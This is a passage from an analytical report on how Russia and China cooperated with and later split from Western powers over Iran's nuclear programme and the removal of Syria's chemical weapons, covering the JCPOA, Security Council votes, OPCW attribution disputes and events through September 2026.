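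This explanation would be wrong if Russia had risked Iran's anger to block the agreement. In an interview that became public in April 2021, Zarif charged that Russia had tried to prevent the JCPOA. A former Russian ambassador to Tehran called the claim surprising and attributed it to a political struggle inside Iran. Obama, by contrast, said there would have been no agreement if Russia had not stayed with the other powers in "insisting on a strong deal" (TASS). Each had a reason to shade his account, as Zarif was defending himself against hardliners who favoured Moscow, and Obama was trying to show Congress that the world supported his agreement. Russia's vote for Resolution 2231 and its work on the uranium support Obama's account, though neither rules out earlier attempts at delay.

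The best explanation for Russia's conduct is that it feared war and wanted to keep its position in Iran. Both motives explain why it helped in the talks while selling Iran arms and reactors, and neither depended on good relations with the West.

### Could Russia gain from either outcome?

Some observers thought Russia had little at stake. Anna Borshchevskaya, quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argued that if the talks failed, Moscow could wait and then expand its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and if they succeeded, it would make sure the terms allowed that expansion. Failure would also have kept Iranian oil off the market and Iran dependent on Russia.

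This argument explains the hedging well, and perhaps the passivity that Arbatov noticed in late 2014. But an indifferent government would have had no reason to take the uranium or give up its veto over the return of sanctions. The argument also leaves out the danger that failure would lead to war. Russia could tolerate either outcome only if nobody bombed Iran, and it could not be sure of that.

### The demand of March 2022

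In 2021 Russia again kept the Iran talks separate from its conflict with the West. The Biden administration was trying to revive the JCPOA, and Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian envoy in Vienna, mediated between the Americans and the Iranians. *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Notte 2023) cites an estimate by Crisis Group's Ali Vaez that Russian diplomacy saved the talks from collapse half a dozen times in the second half of that year. Ulyanov also criticised Iran in public, saying it seemed to be "going too far" by enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

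After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Washington suspended much of its contact with Moscow but exempted the Iran talks. An agreement was close when, on 5 March, Lavrov demanded a written American guarantee that the new sanctions would not hinder Russia's trade, investment or military cooperation with Iran. Ulyanov then said that the guarantee should cover all Russian trade with Iran and all current and future sanctions. Such a promise could have let Russia use Iran to evade the sanctions. A former head of Iran's central bank called the demand "sabotage and ransom", and serving officials criticised it in milder terms.

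Lavrov backed down on 15 March, saying beside the Iranian foreign minister in Moscow that Russia already had its written guarantees in the text of the agreement. The talks still lost momentum because of the delay, according to Crisis Group. They stalled in September, mostly over disputes between Iran and the West, such as the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and an IAEA inquiry into undeclared sites. Notte considers Russia's conduct an important cause of the failure, among several.

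In 2014 Ryabkov had only warned that Russia might use the talks against the West, but in 2022 Lavrov did so. Western sanctions were much heavier this time, and Russia had fewer ties with the West left to protect. Oil may also have mattered, because Western governments were trying to stop buying Russian energy and would have welcomed Iranian supplies. Lavrov complained that the United States was in a hurry to revive the agreement "if only to punish Russia". Ulyanov later denied that extra Iranian oil would affect the market much, and Notte finds it hard to judge how far concern about oil influenced policy.

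Many accounts also cite Russia's need for Iranian drones. This cannot easily explain the March demand, because the United States first reported in July that Russia was seeking them. It better explains why Russian officials later stopped criticising Iran and defended its requests for changes to the text. In May Ulyanov wrote that under different circumstances Russia could probably have helped to complete the agreement, "But not now".

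Russia's behaviour in 2022 suggests that the wish to prevent an Iranian bomb was not enough to secure its cooperation in 2014. Iran was closer to a bomb in 2022 and just as near to Russia's borders, so Moscow should otherwise have been more eager to revive the agreement. Russia's fear of war may have weakened by then, since the agreement had been failing for years without a major attack. But Russia still seems to have wanted Iran's goodwill, because Lavrov dropped his demand within ten days of Iranian officials objecting to it.

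In *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation*, Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024) saw US and Russian alignment on Iran unravelling. When Trump opened talks on a new agreement in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Russia had to either sabotage them, to keep its partner Iran isolated, or try to become a mediator again.

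## What did China contribute, and what did it hold back?

China voted for all four Security Council resolutions that imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and for the one that required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. It led neither effort, but it helped redesign an Iranian reactor and sent warships to escort the shipments of Syria's chemicals. It did not formally support the oil embargo on Iran, and it gave little or no money to the Syrian operation.

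### Sanctions that spared trade

China was Iran's main nuclear partner from 1985 to 1997 and supplied it with four small research and teaching reactors, as Scott explains in *A Nuclear Deal with Chinese Characteristics* (2015). In October 1997 China promised the United States not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and that year it cancelled two power plants it had agreed to deliver.

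After 2006, China supported Russia's efforts to weaken the draft sanctions on Iran and then voted for the weakened drafts. Its representatives told the Council that sanctions were a way to bring Iran back to negotiations and must not disturb normal trade. China had its own trade to protect, as it bought Iranian oil and by 2014 was selling Iran $24.3 billion of goods a year.

Iran needed the oil trade more than China did. In 2014 Iran supplied 9 per cent of China's imported crude oil, while Saudi Arabia supplied 16 per cent. China bought about 20 per cent of Iran's oil exports, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). According to the same analysis, there was some relief in Beijing that Iran was distracting the United States from China's rise, as long as tensions did not get out of control. That would help explain why China was slow to support sanctions, but not why it later worked for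 a settlement.

### Cutting oil purchases without joining the embargo

China refused to join the Western oil sanctions of 2012, but it bought less Iranian oil. Under an American law of December 2011, foreign banks could lose access to the US financial system if they paid Iran's central bank for oil. Banks were exempt if their country had significantly reduced its purchases, and the State Department reviewed each exemption every 180 days. The department granted China an exemption on 28 June 2012, the day the penalty for oil payments took effect.

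China's imports of Iranian crude fell from about 555,000 barrels a day in 2011 to 440,000 in 2012 and 430,000 in 2013, according to Chinese customs data. They rose to 550,000 in 2014 and slipped to 530,000 in 2015. John Garver, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, puts the fall in 2012 and 2013 at 23 per cent and notes that no UN resolution required it (Garver, *China and Iran*, 2016).

Other buyers cut their purchases much more than China did, so Iran came to depend more on China even as China bought less. Iran's total oil sales fell by 46 per cent over those two years, and China accounted for only about 11 per cent of the drop. If China began with 20 per cent of Iran's exports, the 23 per cent cut in its purchases would have left it with nearly 29 per cent of the smaller total.

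China's cut in Iranian oil imports was partly a concession to Washington, but a dispute over payment terms between Iran and the Chinese refiner Sinopec also reduced deliveries in early 2012. In mid-2013 The Diplomat cited reports that Chinese imports had risen by about half in recent months. The interim nuclear deal that November ended American pressure for further cuts, and in 2014 China's purchases returned to roughly their 2011 level.

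Even a partial cut in China's purchases of Iranian oil was valuable. Jeffrey considered the American oil sanctions, which importing countries helped apply, the most effective measures against Iran. China officially opposed such sanctions, but it may have put more pressure on Iran by buying less oil than by voting for weakened resolutions.

### Mediation in the later rounds

In 2012 Garver wrote for the China Research Center that American hopes that China would help settle the Iranian nuclear dispute were misplaced, although some officials in the Chinese foreign ministry favoured helping. By 2016 he thought China had played a significant part in persuading Iran's leaders.

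Garver later attributed the change to fear of war. Israeli leaders threatened strikes in 2011 and 2012, and the United States was making military preparations. A war in the Gulf would have damaged China's economy and might have left the United States in unchallenged military control of the region. China and Iran held more than a dozen high-level exchanges between June 2013 and July 2015. According to Garver, China told Iran that failure to reach a deal would probably lead to war, while an agreement would bring large-scale Chinese help with Iran's development.

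The promise of help is easy to document. In March 2015 the Chinese ambassador, Pang Sen, told an audience in Tehran that an agreement would create "more investment opportunities". The evidence for the warning is weaker. Garver says only that Chinese officials "almost certainly" delivered it. Iran may not have needed the warning, because Israeli leaders were making their threats in public.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear-policy scholar, also argued that many of China's interests matched Washington's and that it could help set a useful precedent for non-proliferation (Zhao, *China and the Iranian Nuclear Negotiations*, 2015). China's foreign ministry had published five principles for a comprehensive solution in February 2014. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, followed with a four-point proposal when the Lausanne talks ran past their deadline of 31 March 2015. He called for political decisions as well as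 technical ones, compromise on both sides, reciprocal steps, and a package settling the remaining issues together.

As Scott summarises them, Wang's points were about how to negotiate, not how many centrifuges Iran could keep. China was also not alone in proposing reciprocal steps, since some Russian experts credit their own government with that approach. When the JCPOA was concluded, Wang said China had offered solutions at moments of deadlock and could mediate fairly because it was "not a focus of the contradiction" (The Diplomat, 2015). The Atlantic Council's *China is the real barometer of the state of Iran nuclear talks* describes China's role as "important if secondary", which fits the evidence better than Wang's account.

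Like Russia, China was preparing for closer relations with Iran. Two Chinese warships visited the port of Bandar Abbas in September 2014, although the Chinese navy had avoided Iranian ports on earlier tours of the Indian Ocean.

### Redesigning the Arak reactor

China's clearest practical contribution came after the agreement, in the redesign of the heavy-water reactor Iran was building at Arak. The original design would have produced plutonium, which can be used in a bomb instead of enriched uranium. The JCPOA required Iran to rebuild the reactor with international help so that it would produce much less plutonium.

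China and the United States agreed to co-chair the working group for the Arak reactor project, according to Iran Watch's *Joint Statement of Intent Concerning the Arak Heavy Water Reactor Research Reactor* (2015). Iran remained the owner and project manager, and China's atomic energy agency was to be the group's main contact with its Iranian counterpart. The Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune reported that, under the official document that followed, China would also help design and build the new reactor.

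China was well placed for this work because it had supplied reactors to Iran before and, unlike the United States, had normal relations with the Iranian government. Russia had a similar advantage in Syria.

After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Britain replaced it as co-chair and China stayed on. A later statement by the parties, quoted by Crisis Group, welcomed Britain and China's continued efforts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) had already reported "important progress" and credited China with promoting it. But the reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

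### What China gave to the Syrian operation

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the UN Security Council on 27 September 2013 that China was ready to send experts and help pay for removing Syria's chemical weapons. He recalled that Japanese forces had used such weapons against China in the Second World War.

By December 2013, China was providing surveillance cameras and ten ambulances, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (2013). The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) listed what each country had contributed by 31 July 2014, after the last declared chemicals had left Syria. The table compares China's contributions with those of five others.

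| Country | Money paid into the three international funds | Main ships and equipment listed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.0 million and €1.5 million | The *Cape Ray*; trucks, armoured vehicles and packaging |
| Japan | $1.0 million and €13.3 million | None |
| Russia | $2.0 million | Naval escort; trucks, water-storage equipment and tents |
| Denmark | $0.6 million and €0.3 million | Cargo ship, naval escort and air transport |
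| India | €0.7 million | None |
| China | None | Naval escort; camera sets and ten ambulances |

Ten months after Wang offered financial support, China had paid nothing into the funds, while even Andorra had given €15,000. China may have paid something later. The funds do not include what governments spent on their own ships and equipment, so China contributed more than its lack of payments suggests. The list mentions no Chinese experts, though it would not show Chinese nationals working for the OPCW.

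Most developing countries did less than China. The Trench's *Getting by with a little help from my friends* found in early 2014 that no African, Latin American or Arab League state had contributed.

The naval escort was China's most visible contribution. The frigate *Yancheng* set out on 31 December 2013 for the Chinese navy's first international convoy mission in the Mediterranean (Zhou, *Chinese warship to escort vessel*, 2014). Chinese ships helped escort the shipments of 27 January and 10 February (Joint Mission, *Further removal of chemical weapons materials from the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2014; *Third shipment of chemical weapons leaves the Syrian port of Lattakia*, 2014). In April, another Chinese frigate, the *Huangshan*, sailed with a Danish warship and a Russian nuclear-powered cruiser on the 13th escort operation (Interfax, *Russia, Chinese, Danish warships aid Syrian chemical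 weapons removal*, 2014).

The convoys could probably have sailed without China, one of seven countries that provided escorts (Trapp, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, 2015). The Diplomat's *China and the Far Seas* (2014) called the Chinese escort an "auxiliary but useful link" and noted that China's existing patrols in the Gulf of Aden had made it possible. The Chinese navy had kept ships there since 2008 to protect merchant vessels from pirates.

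China's contribution was real but small, and its value was mostly symbolic. Having Chinese and Russian warships alongside Danish and Norwegian ones made the removal of Syria's chemical weapons harder to portray as a Western operation. China gave its cameras and ambulances directly to the Syrian government, as Russia did with its trucks, while Western governments sent their equipment through the United Nations.

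### Ten vetoes, all with Russia

Between October 2011 and July 2020, China vetoed ten draft resolutions on Syria, each time with Russia. Its vetoes had no additional legal effect, but they spared Russia from being the only permanent member to block them.

China abstained on six drafts about Syria that Russia vetoed between October 2016 and April 2018. Five of them dealt with chemical attacks, and most of those five would have created or extended an investigation into who was responsible. In February 2017, however, China joined Russia in vetoing sanctions over chemical attacks. It also helped block the referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in May 2014, and later drafts that would have let aid keep crossing the border without the Syrian government's consent.

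This suggests that China objected more to punishment and intervention than to investigation. But Russia was going to veto the six drafts anyway, so the abstentions do not show how China would have voted if its vote had decided the outcome.

### Three explanations of China's conduct

One explanation is that China followed Russia. CSIS's *China Headaches for Iran Deal* summarises the conventional view that China let Russia do the hard negotiating and then supported whatever Russia supported. The ten joint vetoes and the votes on Iran fit this view. But China and Russia could vote alike for different reasons. Trouble in the Gulf could raise the price of Russia's oil exports, while China had to import oil from the region. China also acted without Russia when it cut its oil purchases, took on the work at Arak and abstained on the six drafts on Syria.

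Another explanation is that China was defending state sovereignty. Wang told the Council that China opposed the use of force in international relations, and a 2025 white paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejects both force and "illegal sanctions" against Iran. But China voted four times for sanctions that Iran had not accepted. It may have had the narrower aim of stopping Western governments from overthrowing other countries' leaders. According to Scott, Chinese analysts saw American pressure over Iran's nuclear programme as a means to regime change. Resolution 2118 was easier for China to accept on these grounds because it required Assad to give up his chemical weapons but left him in power.

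China's position in a 2025 dispute at the OPCW is harder to explain as a defence of sovereignty, because China objected to a proposal made on Syria's behalf. Qatar, acting for Syria's new government, proposed that Syria be allowed in exceptional cases to destroy leftover chemical weapons quickly where they were found. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, China's delegation said China would not join a consensus on the draft if its sponsors pushed it through. It complained that the sponsors had ignored other countries' concerns and included matters unrelated to destruction. China also rejected the idea that all members should share the cost, since the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the owner of the weapons responsible for destroying them.

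China may instead have been trying to gain as much as it could while giving up as little as possible. It weakened the UN sanctions on Iran before voting for them. It cut its purchases of Iranian oil, which it could replace, and this protected its banks' access to the American financial system. In Syria, a small contribution gave its navy experience and let the government present itself as a responsible power.

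There is less evidence that China received concessions on other matters. Scott reports that China linked its cooperation on Iran to American arms sales to Taiwan. If China hoped to stop those sales, it failed, as the United States announced a $6.4 billion package for Taiwan in January 2010. China still voted for Resolution 1929 that June. The bargaining explanation can also be applied too widely, because almost any contribution that demanded little of China fits it.

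Of the three explanations, bargaining best accounts for how much China contributed, while China's opposition to regime change helps to explain what it blocked. The third, that China followed Russia, is the weakest general explanation, but Russia's position did affect how openly China would oppose the West.

### When China supported enforcement

| Episode | Did the target consent? | Did Russia agree? | What China did |
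|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2006–2010 | No | Yes | Voted for them after they had been weakened |
| American oil sanctions on Iran, 2012–2013 | No | No | Opposed them but cut its purchases |
| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons, 2013–2014 | Yes, under threat of force | Yes | Voted for it and sent ships and equipment |
| Sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks, February 2017 | No | No | Vetoed them with Russia |
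| Investigations of chemical attacks in Syria, 2017–2018 | No | No | Abstained |

The target country's consent made it easier for China to help, but China did not always require it. UN authority mattered more, since China openly supported only measures that the Security Council had approved. The oil cuts show that China would also change its behaviour without a UN mandate when refusing might have hurt its banks more than complying.

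China openly supported enforcement only when Russia agreed and China had little to lose. These few episodes cannot show which condition mattered more, because the two never occurred separately. The Security Council never voted on a clearer test, such as a UN ban on Iranian oil that Russia accepted but that would have been expensive for China.

In both cases, China left the lead role in enforcement to the United States, Russia and the Europeans. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would require more of China, because no other power could take the lead on its behalf.

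China still seems to prefer mediating to enforcing. In May 2026 Iran's ambassador in Beijing said China had played a key role in Pakistan's mediation between Iran and the United States, according to ANA's *Iran credits China with key role in Tehran-Washington mediation* (2026). Pakistan reportedly wanted China to guarantee any agreement. Afifeh Abedi, an Iranian analyst, told Iran Daily that China would probably help arrange a deal but avoid becoming its guarantor, because a guarantor would be held responsible if either side broke the terms.

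## Why did great-power unity on Syria and Iran break down?

Unity over Syria broke down when the question changed from what chemical weapons Assad had to whether he had used them. Unity over Iran broke down twice, first when the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and again in 2025 when the Europeans restored UN sanctions that Russia and China refused to recognise.

### From disarmament to blame

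Inspectors could verify the destruction only of what Syria had declared, which was 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab (2025). In spring 2014, before the last shipment had left, the OPCW set up a team to look into gaps in the declaration. By May 2026 the OPCW had reported 26 problems and resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

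Chlorine was a separate problem because it has many lawful uses, such as treating water, and a state need not declare it unless it intends to use it as a weapon. Removing the declared stockpile therefore did not stop chlorine attacks, and reports of them multiplied in April 2014. That spring the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but could not identify the attacker. Quillen notes that the weak international response to repeated chlorine attacks left Assad unsure where the American red line was.

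In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the attackers in cases the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. *Collateral Damage?* (Hart and Trapp, 2018) summarises its findings. In 2016 the Mechanism attributed three of its first nine cases to the Syrian government and one to non-state actors. In 2017 it blamed non-state actors for a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh, and the government for the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun on 4 April that year.

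Russia turned against the Mechanism in stages. In November 2016 it voted to extend the investigation for a year, although the investigators had already blamed Assad's forces for chlorine attacks. In February 2017 it joined China in vetoing sanctions based on those findings. On 24 October 2017, two days before the Mechanism reported on Khan Sheikhoun, Russia vetoed a further extension.

In November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the Mechanism for twelve months, and then a Japanese compromise to extend it for thirty days. Russia's own proposal was to renew it for six months, on condition that its findings so far were not treated as final. Notte records that only Bolivia, China and Kazakhstan supported this proposal. The Mechanism's mandate expired that month.

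### Why Russia accepted disarmament but not findings of guilt

Once Assad's chemical stockpile was removed, the United States no longer had its reason for attacking him, but a finding that his government had used chemical weapons would have given it a new one. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had promised Chapter VII measures if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria, so each official finding against the government gave the Council grounds to impose them. Russia could veto the measures, but ending the investigation spared it from having to publicly protect a government that UN investigators had found responsible.

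The sarin finding was more dangerous to Russia than the earlier ones on chlorine. The United States had fired missiles at a Syrian air base without a Council mandate three days after the Khan Sheikhoun attack. A UN finding that Assad was responsible would have helped justify a strike that Russia had condemned as aggression.

Russia also had more at stake in Assad than in 2013, when it was supporting him with arms and Security Council vetoes. On 30 September 2015, less than eight weeks after it voted to create the Mechanism, its air force began bombing his opponents. A finding that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin now reflected on Russia too, because the two air forces were fighting on the same side.

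Russian officials gave technical reasons instead, which had some substance. The investigators never visited Khan Sheikhoun, and some of their samples came from opposition groups or through third parties in Turkey. Hart and Trapp acknowledged in 2018 that experts were still developing the standards for tracing a chemical weapon to its source. But they also cited press reports that OPCW-designated laboratories had matched samples from Ghouta and Khan Sheikhoun with the sarin ingredient that Syria handed over in 2014. Russia challenged that result too, and it is difficult to say what evidence against Assad it would have accepted.

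By 2018 the dispute had become part of the wider quarrel between Russia and the West. That March, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Three months later Britain proposed that the OPCW should itself name those responsible for chemical attacks. A Russian diplomat said the proposal was directed against Russia, according to a TASS report that Notte cites.

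### An attribution team that Russia could not veto

The OPCW's member states adopted the British proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds majority it needed. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team took up cases that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not decided. Russia's representative complained that the team worked "almost autonomously", outside the control of the Executive Council.

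In April 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights, a penalty no member had received before, according to Newsday.

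The OPCW lost its habit of deciding by consensus. Hart and Trapp had warned that forcing a vote to condemn Syria would deepen the divisions among members and make a return to a common approach unlikely. They wrote that the OPCW could instead let other bodies assign blame and keep to matters on which everyone could agree, but that some members would see this as tolerating the use of banned weapons.

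The OPCW could identify who was responsible for chemical attacks and suspend a guilty state's voting rights, but only the Security Council could impose binding sanctions. The strongest penalties came from outside both bodies. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France jointly bombed Syria.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors in. The OPCW suspects that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the chemical programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

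The bombs were the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Sheikhoun, and the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) also reports ingredients for sarin and stocks of hexamine, a stabiliser that had helped investigators link government forces to earlier attacks.

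Syria declared the finds in June, together with another production facility. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were empty. The OPCW had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November a team identified what it believes to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

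The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never be known. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army is investigating. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. The inspectors had to leave Syria for several weeks in spring 2026 because of the war on Iran. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect a "100-percent accurate" declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

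The finds show that Assad's declaration was false, but on their own they do not prove who fired the weapons, and Russia has used that uncertainty. At a UN Security Council meeting on 3 September 2026, its representative said there was still no clear evidence against the former government and that armed groups had repeatedly held parts of Syria. This argument is weak for the finds near the coast, because Assad's government held most of the coast throughout the war. China said in June that the matter "should be swiftly brought to a close", according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

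Yet Russia welcomed the decision to restore Syria's rights, which the United States also supported. Once Assad was gone, the two governments could again agree on disarming Syria, but they still disagreed about who had used the weapons.

### The American withdrawal of 2018

Unity on Iran broke down when the United States, the leading enforcer, left the JCPOA. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018, and by November he had reimposed the American sanctions that the agreement had lifted. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected to the agreement itself, which let some limits expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

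The other five powers stayed in the deal. The EU made it illegal for European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but most large firms left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the deal's limits step by step. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

The US withdrawal immediately divided the United States from its partners. It also gave Iran a reason for the violations that later divided the Europeans from Russia and China. The six powers would probably have had some disputes anyway, because the arms embargo was due to expire in 2020 and the missile restrictions in 2023, and they had disagreed about both in 2015.

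### Two attempts at snapback

On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend the arms embargo on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members, including Britain, France and Germany, abstained.

Six days later the United States tried to restore all the old sanctions through snapback. Resolution 2231 gave any "JCPOA participant" the right to complain and listed the United States as one. American lawyers argued that this definition still held because nobody had amended the resolution. The other parties replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had announced the end of its participation. Lavrov also cited the general principle that a party that disowns an agreement cannot claim rights under it.

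Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Russia, China and the American allies Britain and France, rejected the US complaint, and the Council's president took no action on it. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back in force, but almost nobody applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Britain, France and Germany themselves began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They had offered to wait if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the relief, which would have left more time for talks, but their resolution won only the same four votes (United Nations, *Security Council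 Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran returned. Before the first vote, Russia argued that there were no grounds for snapback and called the three European countries "chronic violators" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Critics also said that the Europeans had skipped the JCPOA's dispute procedure, which allows 35 days to settle a disagreement (Telangana Today (2025)). The Europeans reply that they had opened that procedure in January 2020 and that it had not resolved the dispute.

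A second dispute, over whether the old sanctions still apply, depends on the first. Resolution 2231 was to end on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme, unless the sanctions had been restored before that date. If the European complaint was invalid, the sanctions ended for good that day. If it was valid, they remain in force and only the parts of Resolution 2231 that suspended them have lapsed. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out both positions.

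The resolution's text favours the Europeans, because it let any participant start the return of sanctions by complaining, whether or not that state had kept its own promises. Lavrov's principle was a stronger argument against the United States, which had left the agreement, than against the three European governments, which had stayed. Russia and China weakened their case by proposing to extend the sanctions relief, which suggests they expected sanctions to return unless a new resolution passed. They could reply that they were only trying to prevent a dispute.

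### The war on Iran and the Council's response

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and international inspectors have since been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a much larger attack. Iran struck back at Israel and Gulf states that host American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's seaborne oil passes.

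On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours and its threats to shipping. Bahrain drafted it for the Gulf states and Jordan, and more than 130 countries co-sponsored it. Russia and China abstained, perhaps because they did not want to offend the Gulf governments. A Russian draft that urged all parties to stop fighting, without naming any country, failed the same day. On 7 April, however, Russia and China vetoed a Gulf proposal that encouraged states to coordinate the protection of ships in the strait.

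*Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* (Al-Jbori, 2026) points out that the Security Council made no finding about the strikes that began the war. The United States could have vetoed any such finding.

Diplomacy took place elsewhere. The United States and Iran agreed on a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, and Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April, though the United States continued to blockade Iranian ports. In June they signed a memorandum to end the fighting and reopen the strait. The agreement collapsed within weeks, after attacks on ships and new strikes. Iran again restricted passage, and the United States reinstated its blockade. By mid-September the war was at a stalemate, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Iran was still attacking ships and set an oil tanker on fire on 17 September.

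Russia could avert an American strike on Syria in 2013 by getting Assad to give up his chemical weapons, because the strike was still only a threat. When the Council met in 2026, the attack on Iran had already begun, so Russia had no comparable bargain to offer.

### The veto of 17 September 2026

A committee of Council members was supposed to oversee the restored sanctions, and a panel of experts was supposed to report violations, but neither worked. The committee had no chair, and in April Russia and China rejected the experts the UN Secretariat had proposed. According to Security Council Report, whenever states asked to release frozen Iranian assets, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

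The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. The United States proposed to renew it for a year, and on 17 September eleven members voted in favour. Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

Russian ambassador Vassily Nebenzia said that the draft had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. Chinese ambassador Fu Cong told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired and that forcing the sanctions through would "create obstacles to diplomatic efforts" (China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026)). France replied that snapback had restored Resolution 1929, which created the panel, and that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this. It said the Council therefore had to act on the mandate before it ran out (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

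Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, suggested another motive. She said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia and China had a reason to avoid such reports, but their votes also followed from the legal position they had held for a year. The veto therefore does not show which consideration mattered more.

The veto ended the mandate of a panel that had been without members since snapback revived it in 2025. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the veto did not lift the sanctions and that the committee survives because it has no fixed term. The United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and instead try to get a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated. The Western powers may also set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended the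 panel on North Korea.

These are the main Council votes on Iran since the nuclear agreement:

| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2020 | American draft to prolong the arms embargo | 2–2–11 | Failed |
| 19 September 2025 | Keep UN sanctions lifted after the European complaint | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Russian and Chinese draft to prolong the relief | 4–9–2 | Failed |
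| 11 March 2026 | Condemn Iran's strikes on its neighbours | 13–0–2 | Adopted as Resolution 2817 |
| 11 March 2026 | Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting | 4–2–9 | Failed |
| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee (procedural) | 11–2–2 | Meeting held |
| 7 April 2026 | Encourage states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | Russia and China against | Vetoed |
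| 17 September 2026 | Renew the sanctions experts' mandate | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |

### Which cause would have ended unity alone?

The American withdrawal in May 2018 was enough to end the six powers' joint position on Iran, which had survived four years of open conflict between Russia and the West over Ukraine. The withdrawal did not by itself divide the remaining five, who still agreed in 2020 that Washington had no right to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions.

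Russia's stake in Assad was enough to keep the Council from punishing him, because any penalty needed Russia's consent. But that stake alone did not lead Russia to end the joint investigation, which it agreed to renew in November 2016, more than a year after its air force had joined the war. Russia ended the investigation only when investigators were about to report their findings on a sarin attack over which the United States had already used force.

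The wider rupture between Russia and the United States is a weak explanation for the breakdown, because the two countries kept cooperating after Russia annexed Crimea. They finished removing Syria's chemicals, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism and concluded the JCPOA. In July 2026, when relations were far worse, they still agreed to restore Syria's rights at the OPCW. The rupture probably mattered more for Iran after 2022, when Russia, which had already put its own trade ahead of reviving the JCPOA, came to rely on Iranian drones. But even then it was not the whole explanation, because China also rejected the European snapback and was not fighting a war in Europe.

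Disputes over facts were the weakest cause. Iran had announced its enrichment to 60 per cent and inspectors had measured it, yet the powers still divided over the legal consequences. In Syria the evidence grew stronger over time, from laboratory matches to the munitions themselves, but Russia did not change its position. Uncertainty made that position easier to defend, but the powers probably would not have agreed on a penalty even without it.

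### How long joint enforcement lasted

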